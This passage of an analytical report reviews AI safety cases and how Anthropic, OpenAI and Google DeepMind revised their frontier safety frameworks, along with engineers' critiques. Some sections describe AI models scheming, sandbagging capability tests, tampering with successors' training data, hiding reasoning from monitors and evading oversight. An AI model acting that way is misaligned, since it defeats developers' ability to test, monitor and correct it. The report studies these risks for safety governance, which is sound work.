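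Testers can estimate lower success rates by dividing the task into stages and multiplying the success rates for each stage. Seven stages at 10 percent each give one in ten million. The estimate is right only if the testers measured each stage from a correct start and the task has no shortcuts. Researchers have criticised the method.

The risk also depends on how the developer responds to failed attempts. Clymer and colleagues rejected a calculation that assumes attempts continue regardless, because a developer that catches the first one will probably act to prevent more. Under that assumption, an AI system acting on its own with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe per attempt would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. They instead considered a developer that shuts down all its AI systems as soon as it catches one attempt. Once attempts begin,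 the chance of disaster is then the chance that an attempt succeeds divided by the chance that it either succeeds or is caught. If 1 percent of attempts succeed and staff catch half, this is about 2 percent. The policy greatly reduces the risk, but the risk stays far above one in ten million unless attempts are extremely unlikely.

In other industries, engineers partly bridge such gaps by testing components separately and using their knowledge of how the parts fit together. AI developers can't yet do this because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, they have no comparable understanding of how their models work. That is a good reason to state early objectives in words, as Goemans and colleagues did. They thought that linking test results to a numerical limit on risk would suggest a rigour nobody had achieved, but they acknowledged that an objective in words leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

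### Models that might be hiding something

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) took on the harder problem of scheming, which they defined as an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Such a model might do badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that its developer would release it, or tamper with its successor's training data.

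They broke the probability of disaster into three factors: the chance that the model can scheme, the chance that it will scheme if it can, and the chance that its scheming then causes an unacceptable outcome. A developer could argue that any of the three is low. If each were 1 percent, the probability of disaster would be one in a million. They used this breakdown to organise the argument, and warned that any actual figures would very likely be wrong.

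The first factor is low if the model can't work out that its overseers are an obstacle to its goals and then act on that reasoning, for instance by waiting for a better opportunity. Balesni and colleagues distinguished reasoning that a monitor can easily see in the model's output, reasoning that the model disguises there, and reasoning that leaves no visible trace. The last is the most worrying because they knew of no reliable way to monitor it.

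The developer could address the third factor by arguing that the model couldn't cause catastrophic harm even if it schemed, or that control measures would stop it. Balesni and colleagues treated arguments about the second factor, whether the model would tend to scheme, only as supporting evidence because the science was too immature.

These arguments depend heavily on tests, and a scheming model might sandbag them. One answer is to show that the model isn't capable of sandbagging, but that argument would be circular when the tests measure the abilities that sandbagging requires.

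Another answer is to train the model on examples of excellent performance, so that it can't easily pretend to be incompetent. This works only if the examples bring out the best the model can do. If the model is better at solving physics problems with computer simulations than with algebra, but the examples use algebra, the training may push it towards algebra and make it look less capable than it is. A very advanced model might also resist the training.

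Experts disagreed about whether current models could sandbag, or strategically pretend to be less capable than they were. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely, but Balesni and colleagues, writing the same month, cited research in which AI agents had done it. Tomek Korbak of the British institute co-wrote both papers. Within weeks, Apollo Research, where Balesni and Hobbhahn worked, published another study. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* cast doubt on the argument that models couldn't scheme. Balesni and colleagues had already said that models were close to being capable of the necessary reasoning, and that nobody had yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions behind their arguments.

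Also in November 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. It came closest to a draft of the affirmative case described in Anthropic's 2023 policy, although Grosse stressed that it was not an official plan. The sketches concerned a model capable of sabotage. One relied on examining the model's internal workings for signs of sabotage, another on control measures, and the third on analyzing whether training had given the model any incentive to sabotage. Grosse said none of the three fully dealt with the risk.

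The AI Security Institute was behind much of this work. It had started collaborating with Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI, two leading AI companies and others, and wanted to publish the results where possible so that anyone could build on them. In 2025 four of its researchers, Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving, set out a research agenda in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*.

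The AI Security Institute had warned against expecting high confidence from a sketch written in 2024. It wanted to map the open problems and learn lessons that would apply to later systems. It was also unsure how much formal structure an AI safety case needed, because it expected the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. Safety engineers have objected that the sketches depart from established assurance practice in more basic ways.

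The sketches met the standard the institute had set by giving developers and critics a shared list of what a safety case would have to prove, much of which was unproven. But sketching a case for a hypothetical model is easier than writing one for a real product. Bowman (2025) reported in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that when Anthropic tried to write one for a released model, it found constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

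### Writing safety cases into the frameworks

In January 2025 Pistillo proposed joining the two lines of work in an improved kind of frontier safety policy (FSP), which he called "FSPs Plus". Critics had complained that frameworks were too vague, covered too little and were hard for outsiders to verify. For example, OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with making weapons, which reasonable people could interpret differently.

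His first remedy was to replace each company's own capability thresholds with one standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. For example, a model would need to understand that it has overseers before it could scheme against them. Testers could look for these skills one at a time.

Pistillo accepted that experts might not agree on the list and that models might change faster than a standards body could work. The International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to produce a standard. He suggested that companies start with whatever they could agree on through their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, and let official standards bodies improve it later.

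His second remedy was to require safety cases. A company would write one at set milestones and, ideally, go no further until the case showed that the system was safe. It would check that the case still held after release, and would strengthen its framework whenever a case showed that the promised safeguards were too weak.

Companies otherwise revise their frameworks as they please, and strengthening them in this way would give the revisions a direction. Suppose a company's framework requires a certain level of security, but its staff can't write a convincing argument that this level would keep a new model's weights safe. The company would have to raise the requirement for later models too.

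Pistillo considered the objection that safety cases might never be convincing enough. No developer had published a complete one, and by his account a growing number of researchers already saw the idea as a failed experiment. If companies couldn't write convincing cases, they might break any promise that depended on them.

He proposed letting companies wait to add safety cases to their frameworks until developers had published the first ones, and then phase in the commitment to act on the results. He thought clear arguments would be useful in the meantime even if they fell short of proof. This plan is realistic, but it postpones the only commitment that could stop a release. It also gives companies that don't want to make that commitment a reason to delay publishing a safety case.

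## October 2024 to 2025: the policies are revised as their first safeguards fall due

Three months before Pistillo published his proposal, Anthropic rewrote its policy around something close to a safety case. OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in the first months of 2025. By then the promises of 2023 were starting to affect products. OpenAI wrote in April that it would soon have systems capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm, and in May Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. In most of these revisions, the company required itself to make a better argument for safety but also dropped a firm rule.

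### Anthropic replaces fixed tests with an argument

On 15 October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the sample tasks and pass mark of 2023 and instead required the company to make an affirmative case that each new frontier model was far enough below the thresholds. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) credits "safety case methodologies" as an inspiration. The company argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

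To make the case, Anthropic staff first work out who might misuse the model, how, and what skill they lack that the model would have to supply, and argue that no serious threat has been overlooked. They then run tests that should give strong evidence that the model lacks those skills, and explain the results. They also have to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources can't get dangerous help from a version of the model without its safety training, because a jailbreak or theft could remove that protection. Finally, they informally forecast how much the model's scores might improve before the next round of tests.

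This is recognisably an inability argument, and it resembles the cyber template that Goemans and colleagues published a month later. It also puts the burden of proof where a safety engineer would. If staff can't make the case, Anthropic treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold and applies the stronger safeguards.

Staff write up the argument in a Capability Report. If the model needs stronger safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which argues that the safeguards meet the required standard. For ASL-3, they must state in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were still working after release, and review that evidence regularly. The company must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. These requirements are closer than anything in the 2023 policy to a safety case that a developer maintains throughout a system's life.

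The weak point is that Anthropic judges its own argument. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument succeeds. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they don't need approval from either. Anthropic generally uses comments from outside experts to improve later reports, although it will "likely" ask for them before making high-stakes decisions. It publishes summaries. It also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures, not of whether the safety argument was sound.

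### What Anthropic loosened, and the lapses it admitted

Version 2.0 extended the longest gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, though a fourfold increase in effective compute would still trigger a new round. Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also dropped a rule about using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's abilities, and promised instead to match the effort it expected from real attackers.

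A model's ability to survive and copy itself no longer put it at ASL-3. Anthropic made the ability a "checkpoint" that prompted more tests and faster preparation, because it had concluded that the level of ability it first chose didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote its requirements for ASL-3 safeguards in terms of results. In 2023 it had wanted world-class experts to attack the safeguards and fail. The new wording requires tests to show that attackers are highly unlikely to "consistently" get seriously dangerous help, but it sets no number of hours and no pass mark. The company also has to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. The new standard is more realistic, since somebody will probably get past any filter eventually. But an outsider could have checked whether the experts had failed, whereas "consistently" leaves the company a lot of discretion.

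Alongside the new policy, Anthropic published a review of its first year and admitted four lapses:

- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
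- Its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The extra three days had gone into improving the tests, and it thought the replacement tasks were better than the originals. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it had to get better at tracking its own compliance.

The missed deadline matters least of these lapses, and the missing techniques matter more because leaving them out could have made the models look less capable than they were. Anthropic judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low, and it started tracking such gaps. It deserves credit for publishing all this when nobody could have forced it to. But it responded to the late tests by extending the deadline and to the missing buffer by removing the requirement. Both changes may have been sensible, but a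 company that can relax a rule after breaching it isn't bound by that rule in the way a licensed nuclear operator is.

By version 2.2, Anthropic's policy also had more steps between a missing safeguard and a pause. If ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready for a model that needed them, Anthropic could use quicker or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. If those weren't good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Anthropic kept its promise to pause but expected that it would rarely need such strong restrictions.

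In a footnote, Anthropic also reversed its 2023 position on rivals. It wrote that if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because the extra risk from its models "would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The old exception had required an extreme emergency, but a single careless competitor could trigger the new one if its actions posed a serious risk to the world.

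### An affirmative case about misalignment

Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025, split the threshold for AI research in two. A model reaches the lower one, AI R&D-4, when it can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. It reaches the higher one, AI R&D-5, when it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, bringing about in one year what took two years at the 2018 to 2024 rate. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold growth in the computing power used to train leading models, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a 3-fold gain from improvements after training. Two years at that rate is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

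At AI R&D-4, Anthropic has to write an affirmative case that identifies the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend and explains how it has reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The case should cover the model's abilities, evidence about its goals, monitoring and other safeguards, and the reasoning that connects them. A model that can do a researcher's job is probably too capable for an inability argument, so the case would have to rest on control or trustworthiness.

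No model triggered the requirement in 2025. Anthropic wrote a trial report for Claude Opus 4 anyway and had METR review it, but Anthropic (2025) described the report as "not currently load-bearing" under the policy, meaning that no decision depended on it. In February 2026, two weeks before replacing the whole policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed AI R&D-4 either, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure and that the judgement was more subjective than it liked.

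Version 2.1 also dropped the promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups, so it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When Claude Opus 4 came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to the change in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025). A company spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated". Anthropic later added that the current policy did define ASL-4 thresholds. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the tests to detect when a model was approaching those thresholds.

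Both were right about the text. The policy had thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed warning tests, and Anthropic still planned to explain the safeguards "in a future update". "Quietly" is only partly fair. The changelog inside the policy stated the change plainly, but the short summary on the company's web page mentioned the new promise and left out the old one.

### The security standard changes eight days before the launch

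On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" ones, which Anthropic defined as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The company therefore no longer had to show that its defences would stop such an employee from stealing the model.

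Anthropic argued that these people hardly affected the danger ASL-3 was meant to address. The biological threat it had in mind involved many people using a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak that worked on every request was more likely to cause that than a theft. It also thought few employees could steal the weights. For a model that could automate research, the main worry was sabotage by the model itself.

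This argument is incomplete, because an employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic couldn't patch that as it could a jailbreak. Theft may well be the less likely route, but the changelog doesn't estimate how likely it is or say how many employees have the relevant access. Critics also disliked that the change came eight days before Anthropic announced that it had met the ASL-3 standard.

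Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* explained that the company hadn't yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards, but could no longer rule this out. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stood in for weapons work. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, told *TIME* that its modelling suggested Opus 4 might help someone make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. The safeguards included AI filters that checked users' requests and the model's answers for material on weapons, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and tighter security. Anthropic released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

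This decision is the best evidence from the period that a framework could change what a company did. Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic might have waited to add costly protections until a test showed that the model was dangerous, but under the new rules, failing to show that it was safe was enough to require them. The release doesn't show whether Anthropic would have delayed a product to comply with its policy, because the safeguards were ready in time and the company had made the security standard easier to meet the week before.

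### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, came out on 15 April. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" ratings, which it said had played no part in how it ran the framework, and kept two levels. A model rated High could significantly increase an existing danger. A model rated Critical could create a danger with no precedent. OpenAI tracks three areas:

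| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training make a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack |
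| AI self-improvement | Is worth a very capable mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Does the work of a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time to produce a new generation of models to a fifth, for several months |

OpenAI promised not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards during development. OpenAI hadn't worked out what those would be, so it promised to halt further development at that level until it had.

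For each covered release, staff write a Capabilities Report on the test results. The accompanying Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the protections against each. It also gives evidence of how well those protections work and how much risk remains, and describes what its authors don't know. OpenAI acknowledged that it had adopted both reports from Anthropic.

OpenAI also set out claims that such a report might defend. Against malicious users, a company could claim that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only trusted people have access. Against a model that misbehaves on its own, it could claim that the model can't act alone, has good values, follows instructions, or works under reliable oversight or in a system that gives it no way to do harm. OpenAI listed possible safeguards for each claim and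 ways to measure them. For example, staff could act as a rogue AI agent to see whether the monitors notice.

That is the basic structure of a safety case, with claims, safeguards and evidence in the right order. It is also much better than OpenAI's 2023 method, which was to repeat the tests with the safeguards switched on and rate the model again. OpenAI now called that approach "flawed". A model that refuses every dangerous question in a test may still answer one from somebody who uses a jailbreak.

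The new framework was narrower, though. OpenAI would track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, one of the four original areas, didn't qualify. OpenAI thought the problem largely needed society-wide solutions, and would now handle it through its rules for model behaviour and its bans on political campaigning and lobbying. Nuclear weapons, self-copying and attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards became subjects for research.

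A safety case shouldn't leave out a danger just because it can't be measured, though requiring measurability makes sense for a testing programme. If nobody can measure whether a model is hiding its abilities, the argument for releasing it is incomplete. OpenAI partly allowed for this by asking for a conservative estimate when a model might be deliberately failing tests, and for a report on misalignment when a model with a High rating could carry out a long attack on its own.

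OpenAI made independent checking more conditional. It had promised audits in 2023, but now promised outside tests if it thought a release warranted them and suitable testers were available. Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get an independent opinion on the evidence. The group still only advises the chief executive or a delegate, who also appoints its members. A board committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI did promise to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, with redactions where necessary.

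### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI also added a clause on marginal risk, the risk its models add to that already posed by other developers' models. If another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

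The idea behind this is sound, because a filter on one model prevents little harm if anyone can already download another that explains how to make a virus. But two careless companies could each use the other's product to excuse its own. OpenAI's last condition helps prevent this, because two companies can't each have stronger safeguards than the other. Anthropic's footnote had no such condition.

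Under a less noticeable passage that may matter more, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any High model. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor's model without meeting the conditions in the clause on rivals, which apply only when it formally changes its requirements. This is a serious difficulty for a safety case, because the objective is supposed to define "safe enough" before anyone sees the evidence, and here it can change with the behaviour of the least careful company in the market.

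### Google DeepMind requires a safety case

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind required a document called a safety case before release. Its first framework had tied a safety case to only one level of protection, and no threshold yet required that level. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), from 4 February, extended the requirement to every misuse threshold. It defined a safety case as an "assessable argument" that the company has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level, and cited the work of Buhl and colleagues and the British institute.

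Under this process, staff develop safeguards, test them and write the safety case. The "appropriate corporate governance body" must find it adequate before the model's general release. Staff then update it as they learn more from attacks on the safeguards. For models that might deceive their developers, Google DeepMind expected a similar process, in which it would argue either that the model couldn't seriously undermine human control or that automated monitoring would catch it. The company would test the monitoring against simulated bad behaviour.

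Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 22 September, required the review before any external release of a model that had reached a threshold, not just general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also required a review before large-scale internal use. This was an improvement, because a model can do damage inside a laboratory without reaching a customer. The company also added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

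Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the company had "sharpened" its thresholds, but it had removed the numbers from at least two of them. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as its example of a dangerous acceleration, while version 3.0 called only for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The cyber threshold changed from a tenfold fall in the cost of a serious attack to enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new wording is closer to the harm people care about, but it makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

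Google DeepMind also softened two promises. Staff were previously supposed to update the safety case after release, but now they "may" do so if monitoring shows a need. The company removed a sentence about putting release or development on hold until adequate safeguards were available, although the review still had to come before release. It also listed weak safeguards on other companies' models as a reason its own release might add little risk.

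Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) introduced two earlier warning levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be "significant" but not "severe". One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight. A model at either level gets a residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger left after safeguards. Only a model at one of the higher, critical levels also needs a safety case.

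Google DeepMind had previously described its plans for deceptive models as exploratory or illustrative, and it now committed to regular assessments. But version 2.0 had anticipated a safety case for models at nearly the same level of ability, while version 3.1 calls for one only if the model also reaches a critical level.

In versions 3.0 and 3.1, "the appropriate governance function" approves the safety case, but neither version identifies that function. Version 2.0 had named three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve the company's response when a model came close to a threshold, but it didn't specify which body would review the safety case. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance that names nobody. In a review titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the earlier warning levels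 but complained that the framework doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

The company also doesn't have to publish the safety case. Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it may tell other organisations. A model whose safety case has passed review presumably doesn't pose such a risk. Google DeepMind could therefore follow its framework without any outsider reading a safety case, and the public couldn't tell whether the safety case was rigorous.

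| Revision | Closer to a safety case | Looser or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Requires an affirmative case and written reports | Drops fixed tests and the sixfold buffer; tests less often |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Separates two thresholds for AI research, with a case on misalignment at the lower one | Cancels the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
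| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | No change | Excludes more insiders from the security standard |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Links claims to safeguards and evidence | Drops persuasion; makes outside checks more conditional; allows adjustment for rivals |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Requires a safety case at every misuse threshold | Doesn't name the reviewer; may depend on what other companies do |
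| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Extends review to all external releases and some internal use | Removes numbers from thresholds; makes updates optional |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Adds earlier warning levels and a fuller risk process | Still names no reviewer and requires no publication |

### Reports that came late or not at all

The companies were sometimes slow to publish documents that were already due, even as they promised better ones. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, in March 2025. It published no safety report for weeks, and the first version, in April, had few details, according to Lovely. Google said that the release was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available.

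That explanation was consistent with the framework then in force. Version 2.0 required a safety case review only before "general availability", which it defined as a public release meant for production use without significant restrictions. The company could therefore let the public use an experimental model before finishing the review. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to external releases in general for models that reach a threshold, but it set no deadline for publishing a report.

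OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. OpenAI's new framework covered every frontier model it planned to release, as well as smaller updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in ability, and let its own advisory group decide unclear cases. The company may have been right, because GPT-4.1 was less capable than its best models. But readers had to take its word for this, since the evidence would normally have been in the missing system card.

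The *Financial Times* reported the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, as Lovely noted. OpenAI wrote in its framework that it wanted faster methods because new models now came out more often. It would rely on automated tests for each release and periodically check them with slower studies by experts. This can work if the expert studies are recent enough to show that the automated tests still measure the right thing, but OpenAI didn't commit to a schedule for the expert studies.

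## Safety engineers and outside assessors compare the results with established practice

As AI companies wrote safety cases into their policies, longtime specialists in safety cases began to examine the results. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, set out their doubts in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They presented it at a conference on safety frameworks that the British AI Safety Institute held in Berkeley in November 2024. They asked what the system is, how good it has to be, how the stakes should change the way people build it, and how much to trust it.

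### The system, and the confidence it needs

Bloomfield and Rushby showed how their own field answers these questions by describing eight steps in building something like an autopilot. Engineers describe the environment, write down what the autopilot must do, look for ways it could cause harm, and set safety requirements, including tolerable failure rates. They check that the requirements cover every hazard, then specify how the autopilot will work. Finally, they verify that the finished product meets the requirements, and write a safety case showing that all this is enough.

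By their account, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the product. The fatal mistakes came earlier, when engineers misjudged which hazards the requirements had to cover. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the possible failure of a single sensor.

Bloomfield and Rushby found that most discussion of AI assurance covered general good practice, such as testing, but neglected the setting where people would use the software. American regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software on its own, because the dangers of software depend on what it is connected to.

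A general-purpose model has no single setting, since one customer may use it to write birthday poems and another to help run a chemical plant. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this makes the early steps hard, and that the later ones are hard too because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. They suggest that developers take some representative uses through all eight steps and also consider the worst cases. A risk that is small for each user may become intolerable when millions of people face it every day.

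Bloomfield and Rushby's other main point is that a team can't reach high confidence in a system's safety by applying everyday methods with more effort. In their view, random testing and red-teaming give "very low confidence". Aircraft engineers aim for the worst failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight, a rate too low to demonstrate by flying. If failures occur at a constant rate, testers would need about three billion hours without one, or roughly 340,000 years, to be 95 percent confident of meeting the target. Engineers therefore get most of their confidence from the design and from understanding why it works.

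Bloomfield and Rushby contrasted two arguments that a civil nuclear reactor won't explode like a bomb. One is that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. The other is that it does, but calculations show an explosion to be very unlikely. The first is much stronger, and AI developers have hardly any arguments like it. Bloomfield and Rushby wanted developers to compensate through the design of the whole system, for instance by adding a "guard", a separate component that checks what the main one does and is simple enough to verify thoroughly. None of the company or national frameworks they examined in 2024 mentioned such designs. Companies mostly adjusted the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby likened to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

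That criticism is now partly out of date. Anthropic put filters around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several frameworks now refer to layered defences. But the filters are also AI models, so nobody can verify them in the way a guard must be verified.

The point about confidence still stands, and AI researchers had largely conceded it. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had no well-established methods for arguing that a model with dangerous abilities was safe. The two sides disagree about what to do when they can't be confident enough. Engineers change the design of a critical system, whereas AI developers have usually gone ahead with the best safeguards they had.

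### Borrowing the name without the method

Feakins and colleagues, writing in March 2026, build on the complaint that AI safety cases defend a finished model at launch. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both introduce the safety case as a method with a history in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this history is a reason to use the method for AI only if AI researchers also adopt the techniques that made it useful in those industries. Otherwise, they think people should drop the term and talk about presenting evidence at launch.

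One of their examples comes from the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, which includes the claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". The template's formal structure places evidence directly beneath this claim, with no argument connecting the two.

Evidence doesn't establish a claim by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what testers measured, such as "we ran these tests and found no errors", from the useful conclusion, such as "this program contains no unreachable code". They want the author to state the theory that leads from the measurement to the conclusion. Similarly, a plan to watch for new kinds of cyberattack doesn't show that there is no risk of one. The developer also has to argue that it would notice an attack and stop it before it did serious harm.

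Goemans and colleagues considered this and warned that the harm might come faster than the response. Their text therefore contains at least an outline of the missing reasoning, but a safety case is supposed to include that reasoning in its structure, where a reviewer will look for it.

Feakins and colleagues also note that Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety arguments into hard standards, although British regulators adopted safety cases partly to avoid prescribing fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues considered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the harm reaches that level. Hilton and colleagues, at the AI Security Institute, implied that evidence about an organisation's culture matters only for less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues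 think it matters more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

Some of these objections are weaker than others. One is that Clymer and colleagues want reviewers to read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, although the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But Bloomfield and Rushby recommend much the same thing, "counter-cases" that argue for the opposite conclusion. Safety engineers disagree about good practice, so an AI researcher who sides with some of them hasn't necessarily misunderstood the field.

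Some of the AI work does cover a system's whole life, which is the best reply to the main argument. Buhl and colleagues, for instance, wanted developers to start the case before training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this, and credit Hilton and colleagues with discussing steps during development, but they find both treatments too brief. Their formal argument defeats the case for borrowing only if AI researchers have adopted no relevant technique, and they have adopted several, including structured claims, lists of ways the argument could fail, and a burden of proof on the developer. Because they have borrowed part of the method, the record of other industries gives them some support, though less than they suggest.

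Feakins and colleagues also sketch their own safety case, for a model that might deceive its developer or help someone make weapons. For each danger, they call for evidence from development, during release and after release. In a simplified example about weapons, the developer first records that the training data contains dangerous knowledge and that some of it can't be removed. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, knowing that this works imperfectly, and adds a second kind of training to reduce the remaining risk. A named person then decides whether to accept the risk that is left.

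A reviewer could learn things from such a record that a launch-day test can't show, such as whether anyone tried to clean the data. But AI companies already use these measures, and the sketch draws its evidence from published research rather than a real product. The sketch organizes the available evidence better, but it doesn't supply what is missing, especially a good reason to think that the model will keep refusing when someone finds a new way to ask. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the numerical methods of safety engineering to be difficult to apply to frontier AI.

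### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical systems, makes a more political charge. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", which is keeping terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but changing their meaning so that companies appear to meet standards they don't. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and their main concern is military AI. They think talk of an arms race with China and of human extinction has given companies an excuse for weaker standards. On the podcast *Computer Says Kill*, Khlaaf has also argued that the industry is redefining and shrinking an established field of expertise.

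Khlaaf and Myers West base much of their argument on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in ordinary life. Others could dispute that limit, and elected representatives could reject it. AI companies both measure the risk and decide how much of it everyone else should bear.

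The charge about motives is less convincing. Many people who worry about extinction want AI development to slow down, and Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he would pause it worldwide if he could. Buhl and colleagues also admitted the weaknesses of their own example, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to pass off a weak method as a strong one.

But the question of who decides how much risk is acceptable doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Bloomfield and Rushby, who accuse nobody of bad faith, also call the tolerable level of risk a social and political matter. They note that a British public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it makes such decisions. AI companies can fairly answer that they had to set their own limits in 2023 because no government had told them how much risk was acceptable, but that doesn't explain why they set them without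 asking anyone else.

### Whether arguing for safety distorts judgement

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will manage to write convincing safety cases, and he thinks that trying could do harm. He wrote on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the attempt would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers" because they would be trying to argue that the model was safe. Researchers with that task may look harder for reassuring results than for alarming ones. According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. One reader replied to him that calling the document a risk report instead would hardly make its writers more willing to discuss extreme dangers.

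Feakins and colleagues answer that he has described a badly done safety case, which engineers call "paper safety". When a safety case is done properly, staff gather evidence about hazards throughout development, and the case brings together what they find.

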